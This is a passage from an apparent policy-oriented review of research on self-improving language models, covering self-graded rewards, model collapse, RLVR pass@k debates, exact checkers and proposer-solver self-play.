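The constants α and β determine how fast the solver and the checker improve, with α larger than β, while k and b describe how strongly the gap drives training. As the solver catches up, the gap shrinks and progress slows. Both curves approach their limits exponentially, and the solver's limit is

U_s(∞) = (α·U_v(0) − β·U_s(0) + α·b/k) / (α − β)

Suppose U_s starts at 10, U_v starts at 8, and b is zero. If the checker doesn't improve during training (β = 0), the solver stops at 8, where the checker began. If the checker improves half as fast as the solver, both end at 6. The ceiling therefore depends on the initial gap and on how much of the solver's progress carries over to checking.

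Exponential curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty over ten epochs (passes through the training problems) with R² above 0.9. The fits used all ten epochs, so they test the shape of the curve more than its ability to forecast. A more serious weakness is the measure of uncertainty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own response. By this measure, a model that becomes confident in wrong answers also counts as more capable. Accuracy on MATH did rise in these runs, from 30% to 45%, but it was measured on the training problems.

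They also compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model from different stages of development. The version that had already been through reinforcement learning improved most slowly. Its fitted α was about a ninth of the value for the version with the least prior training, so a served model that has had thorough post-training may have less left to gain. In another experiment, they replaced some of the self-selected responses with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. On MATH, this added 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a small Llama model. On GSM8K, it produced a negligible gain or a loss. It made little difference whether the outside answers came early, late or evenly spread, so a recipient with a small allowance of queries to a hosted model would not need to time them carefully.

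### Knights and Knaves

The experiments above don't show how much worse a closed loop does than the same training on true answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured this on logic puzzles in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a paper mainly from Google. In each puzzle, every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution. Difficulty is easy to control by changing the number of people, since two people allow four combinations and eight allow 256.

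In Qi and colleagues' basic method, the model writes eight solutions to a puzzle and judges each one 16 times. A solution counts as right if at least 60% of the verdicts are favourable, counts as wrong if at least 60% are unfavourable, and is otherwise discarded. Training then makes the approved solutions more probable relative to the rejected ones. Qi and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 4B mostly on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight. Before training, it solved 31.0% of the test puzzles.

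| Training | Model's own verdicts | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| One round, 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| One round in which the model also revises its solutions | 42.2% | – |
| Three rounds on the same puzzles | 44.1% | – |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The 53.3% score in the headline comparison came from two-stage training, so it is not directly comparable with the full range of closed-loop scores, 40.7% to 44.8%. With the same number of stages, true answers raised the score by 5.9 points in one round and 8.5 points in two stages. They mattered most in the second stage. A model that used its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and true answers only on those with four or five people also reached 53.3%. This suggests that a recipient with a limited supply of true answers should use them on the harder problems.

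The closed-loop figures are also slightly inflated, because Qi and colleagues tried several thresholds for the verdicts and the table gives the best result for each method. Results in the two-stage runs ranged from 40.1% to 44.8%. Without true answers, a recipient would have no sure way to pick the best threshold.

Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the result of training on true answers. Grading and revising its own solutions raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%, against 53.6% with true answers, a difference within the variation between test runs. However, the 53.6% comes from a single round. A second stage with true answers had added 6.7 points for the 4B model, and Qi and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the 12B model. The result shows that a capable model can do without true answers for one round on these puzzles, but not whether it would do as well without them over several.

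Other models did worse. Gemma 3 1B went from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, and most thresholds lowered its score. Qwen2.5-7B gained about 2 points from its own verdicts and 13 from true answers. When Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on a general collection of reasoning questions, many without checkable answers, it gained 1.6 points on a set of MATH problems and lost 0.2 on GSM8K.

After three closed-loop rounds, the 4B model's single-attempt score on the puzzles had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its pass@32 had risen only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model had become more reliable on puzzles it could already solve within 32 attempts, but there was little sign that it could solve new ones.

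### Rewards from confidence and majority votes

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for agreeing with itself, without explicit verdicts on its answers. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question several times, and every attempt that reaches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. R-Zero, which also generates its own problems, trains its solver this way. Other methods reward confidence, using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. As with GRPO, a recipient using either kind of reward needs the weights and training hardware, or a host that runs the training.

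*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose and then fell under each of five self-graded rewards. The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training on the model's majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, its answers to the same problem agreed more and more often while its accuracy dropped.

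Training failed in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers very short, because every extra token lowers the product of the probabilities. Two rewards for low entropy (low average uncertainty per token) led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was majority voting or a measure called self-certainty. He et al. varied the main training settings and found that nearly all of them changed only when the collapse happened. With the most stable combination, it happened after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

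Their explanation starts from the effect of one update. If the majority answer has probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the best possible update changes p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, 93% and 97%. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Real updates move the probability only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that it still approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share. When they trained a model on single problems, 22 out of 25 runs only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Two runs turned a wrong answer into a right one, and one did the reverse.

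This explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. If the majority answers never changed, accuracy would level off at the share of problems where the first majority was right, which is usually above the starting accuracy. In the worst collapses, however, almost no rewards match the true answers, so majorities that were right must have become wrong. Shared weights are a plausible cause, because an update that increases agreement on one problem also changes the answers to others.

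The exception for small datasets fits this explanation. With 32 or 128 training problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Training on the smaller sets also kept the model closer to its starting point. Accuracy on other mathematics problems improved even when He and colleagues chose 32 training problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. A recipient could therefore train safely on a few dozen target problems, as He and colleagues did with 40 competition problems, but this would give only a modest improvement, with no path to continued growth.

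He and colleagues also measure how soon the collapse happens, using the "Model Collapse Step", the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true answers. For seven models it ranged from 14 to 195 under deliberately aggressive settings. Models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, and the measurement took less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. A government deciding which model to serve could use such a test to estimate how much a recipient with a good checker could improve the model, although seven models make a small sample. The researchers list the test as needing no true answers, but their definition uses them, so someone without an answer key would have to detect the collapse in another way.

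Self-grading did not follow this pattern in Countdown, a number game in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Such an expression is hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. He and colleagues used the model's own judgments of its answers as rewards, and accuracy kept rising after the quality of the rewards dipped temporarily. The accuracy of an instruction-trained version rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without instruction training succeeded with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another. A few lines of code would do the same check without error, so a recipient would rarely need the model for a task like this.

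### A stricter filter

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) reports the best closed-loop results on harder material. The experiments used Qwen3 models that had already had extensive post-training, and questions in mathematics, science and programming without their answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each solution in three ways. It tried to reconstruct the question from the solution alone and compared the result with the original, looked for errors of fact and logic, and judged whether the solution was correct. The model ran each check five times, and a solution entered the training set only if every verdict was favourable.

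A single round improved Qwen3-4B on all six held-out tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (used here for science) | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

The average gains are 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The figures in the abstract are about twice as large because they add the gains on the two tests in each field instead of averaging them. The 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter models also improved on average in every field, though mostly by less.

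Two differences may explain why Lee and Liang found these gains when Sun and colleagues found that post-trained models improve slowly and He and colleagues observed collapses. Lee and Liang ran only one round, and every method that He and colleagues tested also did well at first. Lee and Liang's filter was also much stricter than a majority vote. When a single question about correctness replaced the three checks, the average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at programming.

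The models still had some outside help, because Lee and Liang chose which version of each trained model to keep by its scores on separate tests with known answers. They also discarded solutions with incomplete reasoning, which may have taught the models to finish within the length limit. The untrained 8B model scored lower in programming than the untrained 4B model, so the starting scores may have reflected something besides ability.

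Lee and Liang also applied the same checks to the original model at test time, letting it write up to eight solutions and return one that passed. Qwen3-4B then scored 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT, almost as high as after training. Training therefore mainly reduced the computation needed to get results that the original model could already reach, from up to 168 calls per problem to one. That could matter a great deal to a recipient with few chips, but it is an improvement in reliability and efficiency, with no evidence of a new capability.

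A recipient with hosted access could generate the data for this recipe, but the roughly 53,000 mathematics questions would require about 425,000 solutions and up to 8.5 million checking calls. A host that logs requests could easily notice that many.

### Why checker errors matter more on hard problems

Suppose a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and a checker accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

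p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

With a at 90%, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 10% of wrong answers accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

At a success rate of 1%, 1,000 attempts contain 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. The checker keeps 9 of the right answers and 99 of the wrong ones. Keeping all 10 right answers would hardly help. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, about one would remain beside the nine right ones. Each tenfold fall in the success rate requires a roughly tenfold cut in the share of wrong answers accepted to keep the data equally clean. A recipient therefore needs a far better checker to solve problems on which the served model almost always fails than to make that model more reliable on ordinary ones.

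More sampling doesn't solve this. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) questions whether a model can keep generating solutions until it gets a correct one. This works with a perfect checker, but unit tests and model judges let some wrong solutions through. By the formula above, a recipient that samples until the checker accepts an answer will be right 8% of the time in the 1% case, whether it can make a hundred attempts or a million.

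Data with 8% correct answers is still better than the model's own 1%, so training on it could help. The result of repeated training depends on whether the checker's errors are random. In the first column below, the checker accepts each wrong answer with a 10% chance. In the second, the model gives the same plausible wrong answer in 10% of its attempts, and the checker always accepts that answer and rejects every other wrong answer. The checker's average error rate at the start is about the same in both columns. The table assumes that each round of training reproduces the mix of accepted answers exactly.

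| Round | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy with one repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 45% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 7% |
| 4 | 99% | 6% |

Right answers keep an advantage in every round and eventually become the majority if the errors are random. If the same error keeps recurring, the first round looks just as good, but the wrong answer then replaces the right one. This second pattern resembles the early gains, quick saturation and falling pass@k that Song and colleagues found.

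Their other measurements suggest that many errors do repeat. When Qwen-1.5 models judged the same answers 64 times, the larger models mostly gave the same verdict every time, so asking again would correct few of those mistakes. However, verdicts from different kinds of check were only weakly correlated, and accepting only answers that passed all of them usually worked better than using any one check. That may be why Lee and Liang gained so much from using three different checks.

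A model that grades its own answers poorly can still improve by training on them if the problems are easy enough. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two or three people, about 62% of which it could already solve, so right answers were plentiful. In a sample of 100 solutions, it initially accepted 52% of the right ones and 42% of the wrong ones, yet its accuracy on the puzzles rose by almost ten points after one round. Its grading also improved, and after that round it accepted 62% of right solutions and only 18% of wrong ones. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 32% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, which left it almost nothing to learn from.

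Reinforcement learning can also work with noisy rewards, since right answers still earn more on average as long as the checker accepts them more often than wrong ones. On hard problems, though, wrong answers can receive most of the rewards. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains a right answer 8% of the time, while a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers approves at least one of them in more than half of the groups. Gains under noisy rewards can also be mistaken for new ability, because even random rewards can bring out an ability that a model already has. An exact checker accepts no wrong answers, so every accepted answer has the property it tests for, however rarely the model succeeds.

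## Experiments with exact checkers

When a model grades its own answers, grading mistakes can explain why it stops improving. An exact checker rules out that explanation. If a model trained with one still improves only on problems it could already solve occasionally, the limit must lie in the model or the training method. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this happens under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where an answer key covers only the final answer, and from programming, where a computer can run the solution.

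### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models that other groups had trained with RLVR with their base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and MATH. The comparison also included a Llama model, two programming models and a model that solves mathematics problems from pictures.

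The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models matched them after tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more. On Minerva, a collection with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the DAPO team's model was nearly 30% ahead of its base model with one attempt, but the base model overtook it with more attempts.

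Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves to follow how it changed during training. They used GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on those and on 821 similar ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
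| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses at 256 attempts are small compared with the gains on a single attempt, and were still under one point after 150 steps. Reinforce++, one of five other algorithms in the comparison, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. The lack of improvement at 256 attempts matters more than the small decline. Before training, the model failed all 256 attempts on about a third of the problems, and after 450 steps it did so on slightly more than a third.

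The pattern also holds for individual problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues tried several ways to stop the narrowing. Sampling more randomly from the trained model helped a little, but not enough to match the base model, so lost randomness explains only part of the effect. Generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a weak KL penalty, which should keep the model close to its starting point, barely changed single-attempt accuracy and made the score at 128 attempts much worse.

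### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k may overstate a base model's ability when the checker tests only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get the right answer to 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that writes a thousand flawed solutions will sometimes reach the right number.

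Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a problem as solved only if some attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a written rationale. They re-examined the DAPO model and its base model, one of the pairs that Yue and colleagues had tested. When only final answers counted, the base model again caught up. When the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition's problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

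The trained model showed no such advantage on Minerva, and little on two easier collections. The measure also relies on another language model, an 8-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had this model judge each solution several times and checked some of its judgments by hand, but it could still favour the long, orderly solutions that reinforcement learning tends to produce. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

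Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions to five of six such problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one. The AIME sample is too small to be conclusive. The base model also overtook the trained one in programming, where luck rarely gets a program through a full set of tests. Lucky answers probably account for part of the base model's lead on AIME, but not for its lead in programming.

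Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding final answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 70% reason badly and are right 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.34. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage as the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Sound attempts get an advantage of +1.18 on average and flawed ones −0.51, so training favours sound reasoning. The effect requires only that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning.

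However, GRPO rewards a correct answer equally whether the reasoning behind it is sound or flawed, and in this example a fifth of the correct answers come from flawed reasoning. Once every attempt at a problem succeeds, all the advantages are zero, so training on that problem no longer discourages bad reasoning. This may be why Wen and colleagues still found many flawed rationales late in their training run, on problems that the model by then answered correctly almost every time.

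### Filtering on the reasoning

Filtering can remove flawed rationales before a model trains on them. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) did this for GSM8K with a program that recomputes the arithmetic in each solution. The program also checks for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. Qwen3-4B-Thinking generated eight solutions per problem in each of five rounds, and each round continued from the previous round's model.

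| Condition for keeping a solution | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Matches the model's most common answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

After one round, the stricter filter did no better than filtering on answers alone, but its gains continued in later rounds while the others stalled. On MATH problems, which were not used in training, the stricter filter raised accuracy from 45.5% to 51.2%, while filtering on answers alone raised it only to 46.2%.

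The filter rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, but some were probably sound. The program matches names and numbers by simple text patterns, so it can flag a legitimate change in a running total as a contradiction. It also accepts the arithmetic if 80% of the calculations it can read are correct, or if it can't read any. The starting score may be too low, because Zhang cut off answers at 2,048 tokens and this model tends to reason at length. Some of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the limit. The limit applied to every row of the table, so the differences between rows are better evidence than the total gain.

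Recomputing arithmetic takes little compute and needs no second model, and it is as easy to do with text from a hosted model as with text from the recipient's own model. However, few subjects have steps that a short program can recompute. A proof checker verifies every step, so it rejects correct conclusions reached through invalid steps, but someone has to state the problem in the checker's language first.

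### Longer training on more kinds of task

ProRL, which NVIDIA published in 2025, is the best-known counterexample to the claim that RLVR can't expand the range of problems a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and ended too early for real exploration. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a varied set of tasks. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy, but periodically reset that copy so the model could keep changing. They reported higher pass@k than the base model at every k, and successes on problems that the base model had never solved.

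Whether the base model "never" solves a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. One of ProRL's examples was colouring networks larger than any in the training set. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the base model also solved most problems of this kind when given thousands of attempts, though it still trailed the trained model on the box-moving task. Across all their tests, the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it learned to solve through training.

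ProRL therefore gives both sides some support. Long training made some previously impractical tasks easy, but it also made the model less likely to find rare solutions on other tasks. Averages over a whole test collection mostly reflect these losses, even though the gain on a single well-chosen task can be very large.

### New combinations of known skills

Smaller experiments allow more control over what a model had already learned. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown. They classified solutions by shape, such as A ÷ B + C for 9 ÷ 3 + 1. They removed this shape and all four-number shapes that extend it from the training set, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on the rest.

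The model learned to solve the missing puzzles anyway. It produced the three-number shape first and the four-number extensions later, which suggests that it assembled them from parts it had practised. In a separate test, models trained on all shapes with three and four numbers also improved on longer puzzles. They solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

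The base models could already write expressions with the missing shapes, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training taught the model when to use these shapes. Park and colleagues decline to call this either sharpening or discovery, and their data fit both descriptions.

Some shapes stayed hard, such as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, where a model has to write the first division before it has worked out the bracket. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used shapes of this kind, compared with 88% for divisions that split the numbers into two equal groups. Park and colleagues found a similar bias in Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes computer-checked proofs. In the examples it had learned from before reinforcement learning, 35% of the proofs left most of the work to the second part. After reinforcement learning, the share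 was 29% on the same theorems. If training mainly rewards structures that a model already handles well, the model will produce fewer of the others, even when the checker accepts both.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested how much the starting skills matter. They invented thousands of biographies so that Qwen2.5-1.5B couldn't have seen the facts in pretraining. The model had to remember some facts and read others in the prompt. A combined question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who the partner is.

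One version of the model practised remembering and reading separately. Another practised questions that combined the two skills from the start, and scored 90% on familiar types of question but only 18% on questions involving a relation absent from its training questions. Reinforcement learning on more combined questions barely improved that version. The version with separate skills started at 35% on familiar types and 24% on unseen relations, and nearly doubled its scores after reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. Models that had practised only one of the two skills did not generalise well after the same training. Models that had practised a small number of combined questions gained almost nothing, despite similar starting scores.

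The same difference appeared over repeated attempts. After separate practice, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed clearly ahead of its starting version through 512 attempts, but after combined practice the starting version caught up by 32 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, the model with separate skills usually failed by misreading the prompt early on. Afterward, most of its remaining mistakes came late and involved a fact it should have remembered.

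Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created a mechanism that the starting model lacked. The practical gain is clear, but showing that the starting model lacked the mechanism would take more than 512 attempts, because ProRL's base model solved most of its colouring problems only after thousands. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tests, training on as few as 50 examples that combined the skills produced a significant improvement, with either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Since so little training was enough, the model may already have been close to combining the skills.

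### Worked solutions for the hardest problems

In RLVR, a model earns no reward on problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to teach the model to solve such problems gradually. They give the model 256 attempts at every training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts it needed. Then they fine-tune the model on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of the problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Finally, they run GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough to produce some successes. They repeat this cycle three times, remeasuring difficulty each time.

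Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. Because every round included teacher solutions, the experiment doesn't show what ordering the problems by difficulty would achieve on its own.

The starting scores also look suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge competition solutions solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt here, and only 17% within 256 attempts. Something in the test set-up probably held it back, perhaps a limit on answer length. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to answer within that limit, which teacher solutions would help with.

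Even so, each model received only 60 to 103 worked solutions from outside over the three rounds. A recipient could pay mathematicians to write that many, but would struggle to get them from the served model, because the most useful problems are the ones that model fails to solve.

### Self-training without a stronger model

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) removed every stronger model from the training loop. The task is to work out a text-editing rule from examples and write it as a program in a small language. If "Zoe Lee" becomes "L" and "Al Roy" becomes "R", the rule might be to take the first letter of the surname. Taking the third character from the end also fits both examples but fails on "Ann Smith". The model sees two examples, and an exact interpreter runs its program on those two and on others the model hasn't seen.

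A computer can easily generate new tasks by writing random programs, running them on invented names, dates and codes, and keeping the results as examples. Recovering a program from its results is much harder than running it, so the supply of checkable problems is practically unlimited.

The base model was a Qwen3-4B already trained on programs in the language with up to three parts. In each of two STaR rounds, the current model attempted new tasks, the interpreter identified the programs that also worked on the hidden examples, and the next version trained on those. The easy test set had 200 tasks with up to three parts, and the hard set had 200 with up to four. The table shows one training run.

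| Attempts per task | Easy, base model | Easy, after two rounds | Hard, base model | Hard, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 38.0% | 22.5% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Strozzi ran the training four times. In every run, on both sets, the trained model was ahead at 8 attempts and the base model was ahead at 64. The gains also shrank after the first round. Averaged over the four runs, the first round added 7.2 points at 8 attempts on the easy set and the second added 1.9. On the hard set, they added 5.1 and 2.8. Strozzi calls this amplification and reserves "compounding" for gains that grow from round to round or let the model solve problems the base model can't.

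The training data became more varied even though the trained model could solve fewer tasks in 64 attempts. The average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1. Monitoring only the variety of the training data would not have revealed the drop in solvable tasks.

At 64 attempts, the base model led by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200, depending on the run and the test set. Strozzi compared all four runs with a single measurement of the base model on each set, so one lucky measurement would have inflated its lead over all four. At 8 attempts, the base model's score on the easy set ranged from 90 to 99 tasks across six ways of dividing the examples. The smallest leads could therefore be partly due to chance, though the largest are harder to explain by chance.

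Counting 64 attempts also assumes that someone can recognise the right program. On another 11% of tasks in each set, the base model found a program that fitted the two visible examples but never one that worked on the hidden ones. A user with a real task has only the visible examples, so they can't tell such a program from a correct one. The interpreter makes no errors, but two examples don't fully specify what the user wants. Strozzi trained a second copy of the model to choose among the programs that fitted, and it picked a correct one on 9.1% more of the tasks than a simple choice did.

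The experiment was small, covering one model, one language and two rounds, and training changed less than 1% of the model's parameters. Each round trained only on its own data, which may have made the narrowing worse. The method also trains the model to imitate successes without rewarding exploration, and Strozzi warns that other kinds of training could behave differently. The whole loop ran on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so a recipient could run a far larger experiment. Strozzi's result shows that unlimited tasks and an exact checker don't guarantee continued growth, but it doesn't show what thousands of steps on varied tasks would do.

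### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single factor separates those that found new abilities from those that didn't.

| Experiment | Starting point | Training | Most attempts per problem | Result at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, own run | Pretrained 7B model | 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems | 256 | Base model slightly ahead |
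| ProRL, as Wu and colleagues tested it | 1.5B model | Thousands of steps on varied tasks | 8,192 on most tests | Base model ahead overall, trained model ahead on some tasks |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5B model with both component skills | 12,800 combined questions | 512 | Trained model clearly ahead |
| Cai and colleagues | Five models of 7B to 8B | Three rounds with teacher solutions | 256 | Trained model ahead by 9.8 points on average |
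| Strozzi | 4B model that knew the language | Two rounds of STaR | 64 | Base model ahead |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of starting skill, because Cheng and colleagues varied it while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. Their result also fits Countdown, where the models already knew the operations and had to learn when to combine them. A deployed model with broad knowledge and many skills it has only partly learned to combine may therefore improve more than its test scores suggest.

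Longer training doesn't reliably help on its own. In Yue and colleagues' run, the base model's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts grew with every checkpoint. ProRL trained for much longer, but it also used more varied tasks and controlled the model's drift differently, so we can't credit its successes to length alone. Task variety could plausibly explain them, since practice on small networks could make larger ones solvable, but none of these experiments isolated its effect.

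The number of attempts allowed affects whether a model appears to have gained a new ability, more than either side of the debate tends to acknowledge. ProRL gained a new ability to colour networks when judged at 64 attempts, but mostly became more reliable when judged at 4,096. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on how long an attempt takes. A recipient can easily check thousands of attempts at short puzzles, but not thousands of attempts at a task that takes a day.

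### Reliability on long tasks

Training that only makes a model more reliable on short problems can still extend what it can do on long ones. In Yue and colleagues' run, single-attempt accuracy on MATH problems rose from 34.5% to 76.3%, while the share solved within 256 attempts hardly changed. If a task required ten steps in a row, and each model's chance of completing a step equaled its single-attempt accuracy, the base model would complete the task about once in 42,000 attempts and the trained model about once in 15.

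Testing the whole task would show the model solving something that had been out of practical reach, even though testing each step separately would show no new ability. This may explain some of ProRL's gains, since colouring a network or planning a series of moves requires many correct decisions in a row. It also lets self-training continue, because once the model occasionally completes long tasks, the checker can approve those attempts and the next round can train on them.

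The advantage is much smaller if the recipient can check each step. The base model could then retry each step until it succeeded, and would need about 29 attempts to complete all ten, compared with 13 for the trained model. Reliability matters most where a checker can judge only the finished result, such as a large program that has to run as a whole. Real steps also vary in difficulty, and if training has made the model worse at even one of them, that step can stop the whole task.

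A recipient that holds the weights can guard against that by keeping the original model. It can try each problem on the trained model first, then give the original model many attempts at the problems the trained model fails, using an exact checker to test the answers. A recipient with hosted access can use the served model in the same way to back up its own trained model, as long as the host allows enough requests.

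## Experiments in which the model writes its own problems

An exact checker is useful only while the model has problems left to learn from, and as the model improves, more of the problems in a fixed collection become too easy. Strozzi avoided running out of problems by generating random programs, but a person had designed the language and the method for generating programs, and the tasks didn't get harder as the model improved. Other researchers have trained the model itself to write problems of the right difficulty.

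### A proposer and a solver

In proposer-solver self-play, a language model writes a problem as the proposer, then attempts it several times as the solver. The solver earns a reward for each right answer. The proposer's reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Both roles may use the same weights with different prompts, or each may start as a separate copy of the base model.

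*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that writes its own problems and has an exact checker. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver receives two of these three and must supply the third. The system used no collected problems, while others in the same comparison used between 2,000 and 484,000. R-Zero (2025) has no interpreter and relies on majority votes instead.

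The reward formulas appear side by side in Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that count as right, the proposer earns

Absolute Zero: 1 − p if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0

R-Zero: 1 − 2·|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating earlier questions

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward, Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward, R-Zero (no repetition) |
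|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver solves at least once, while R-Zero's gives it to problems the solver gets right half the time. In R-Zero, p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. It can't reach zero, because at least one attempt always gives that answer. If ten attempts give ten different answers, p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

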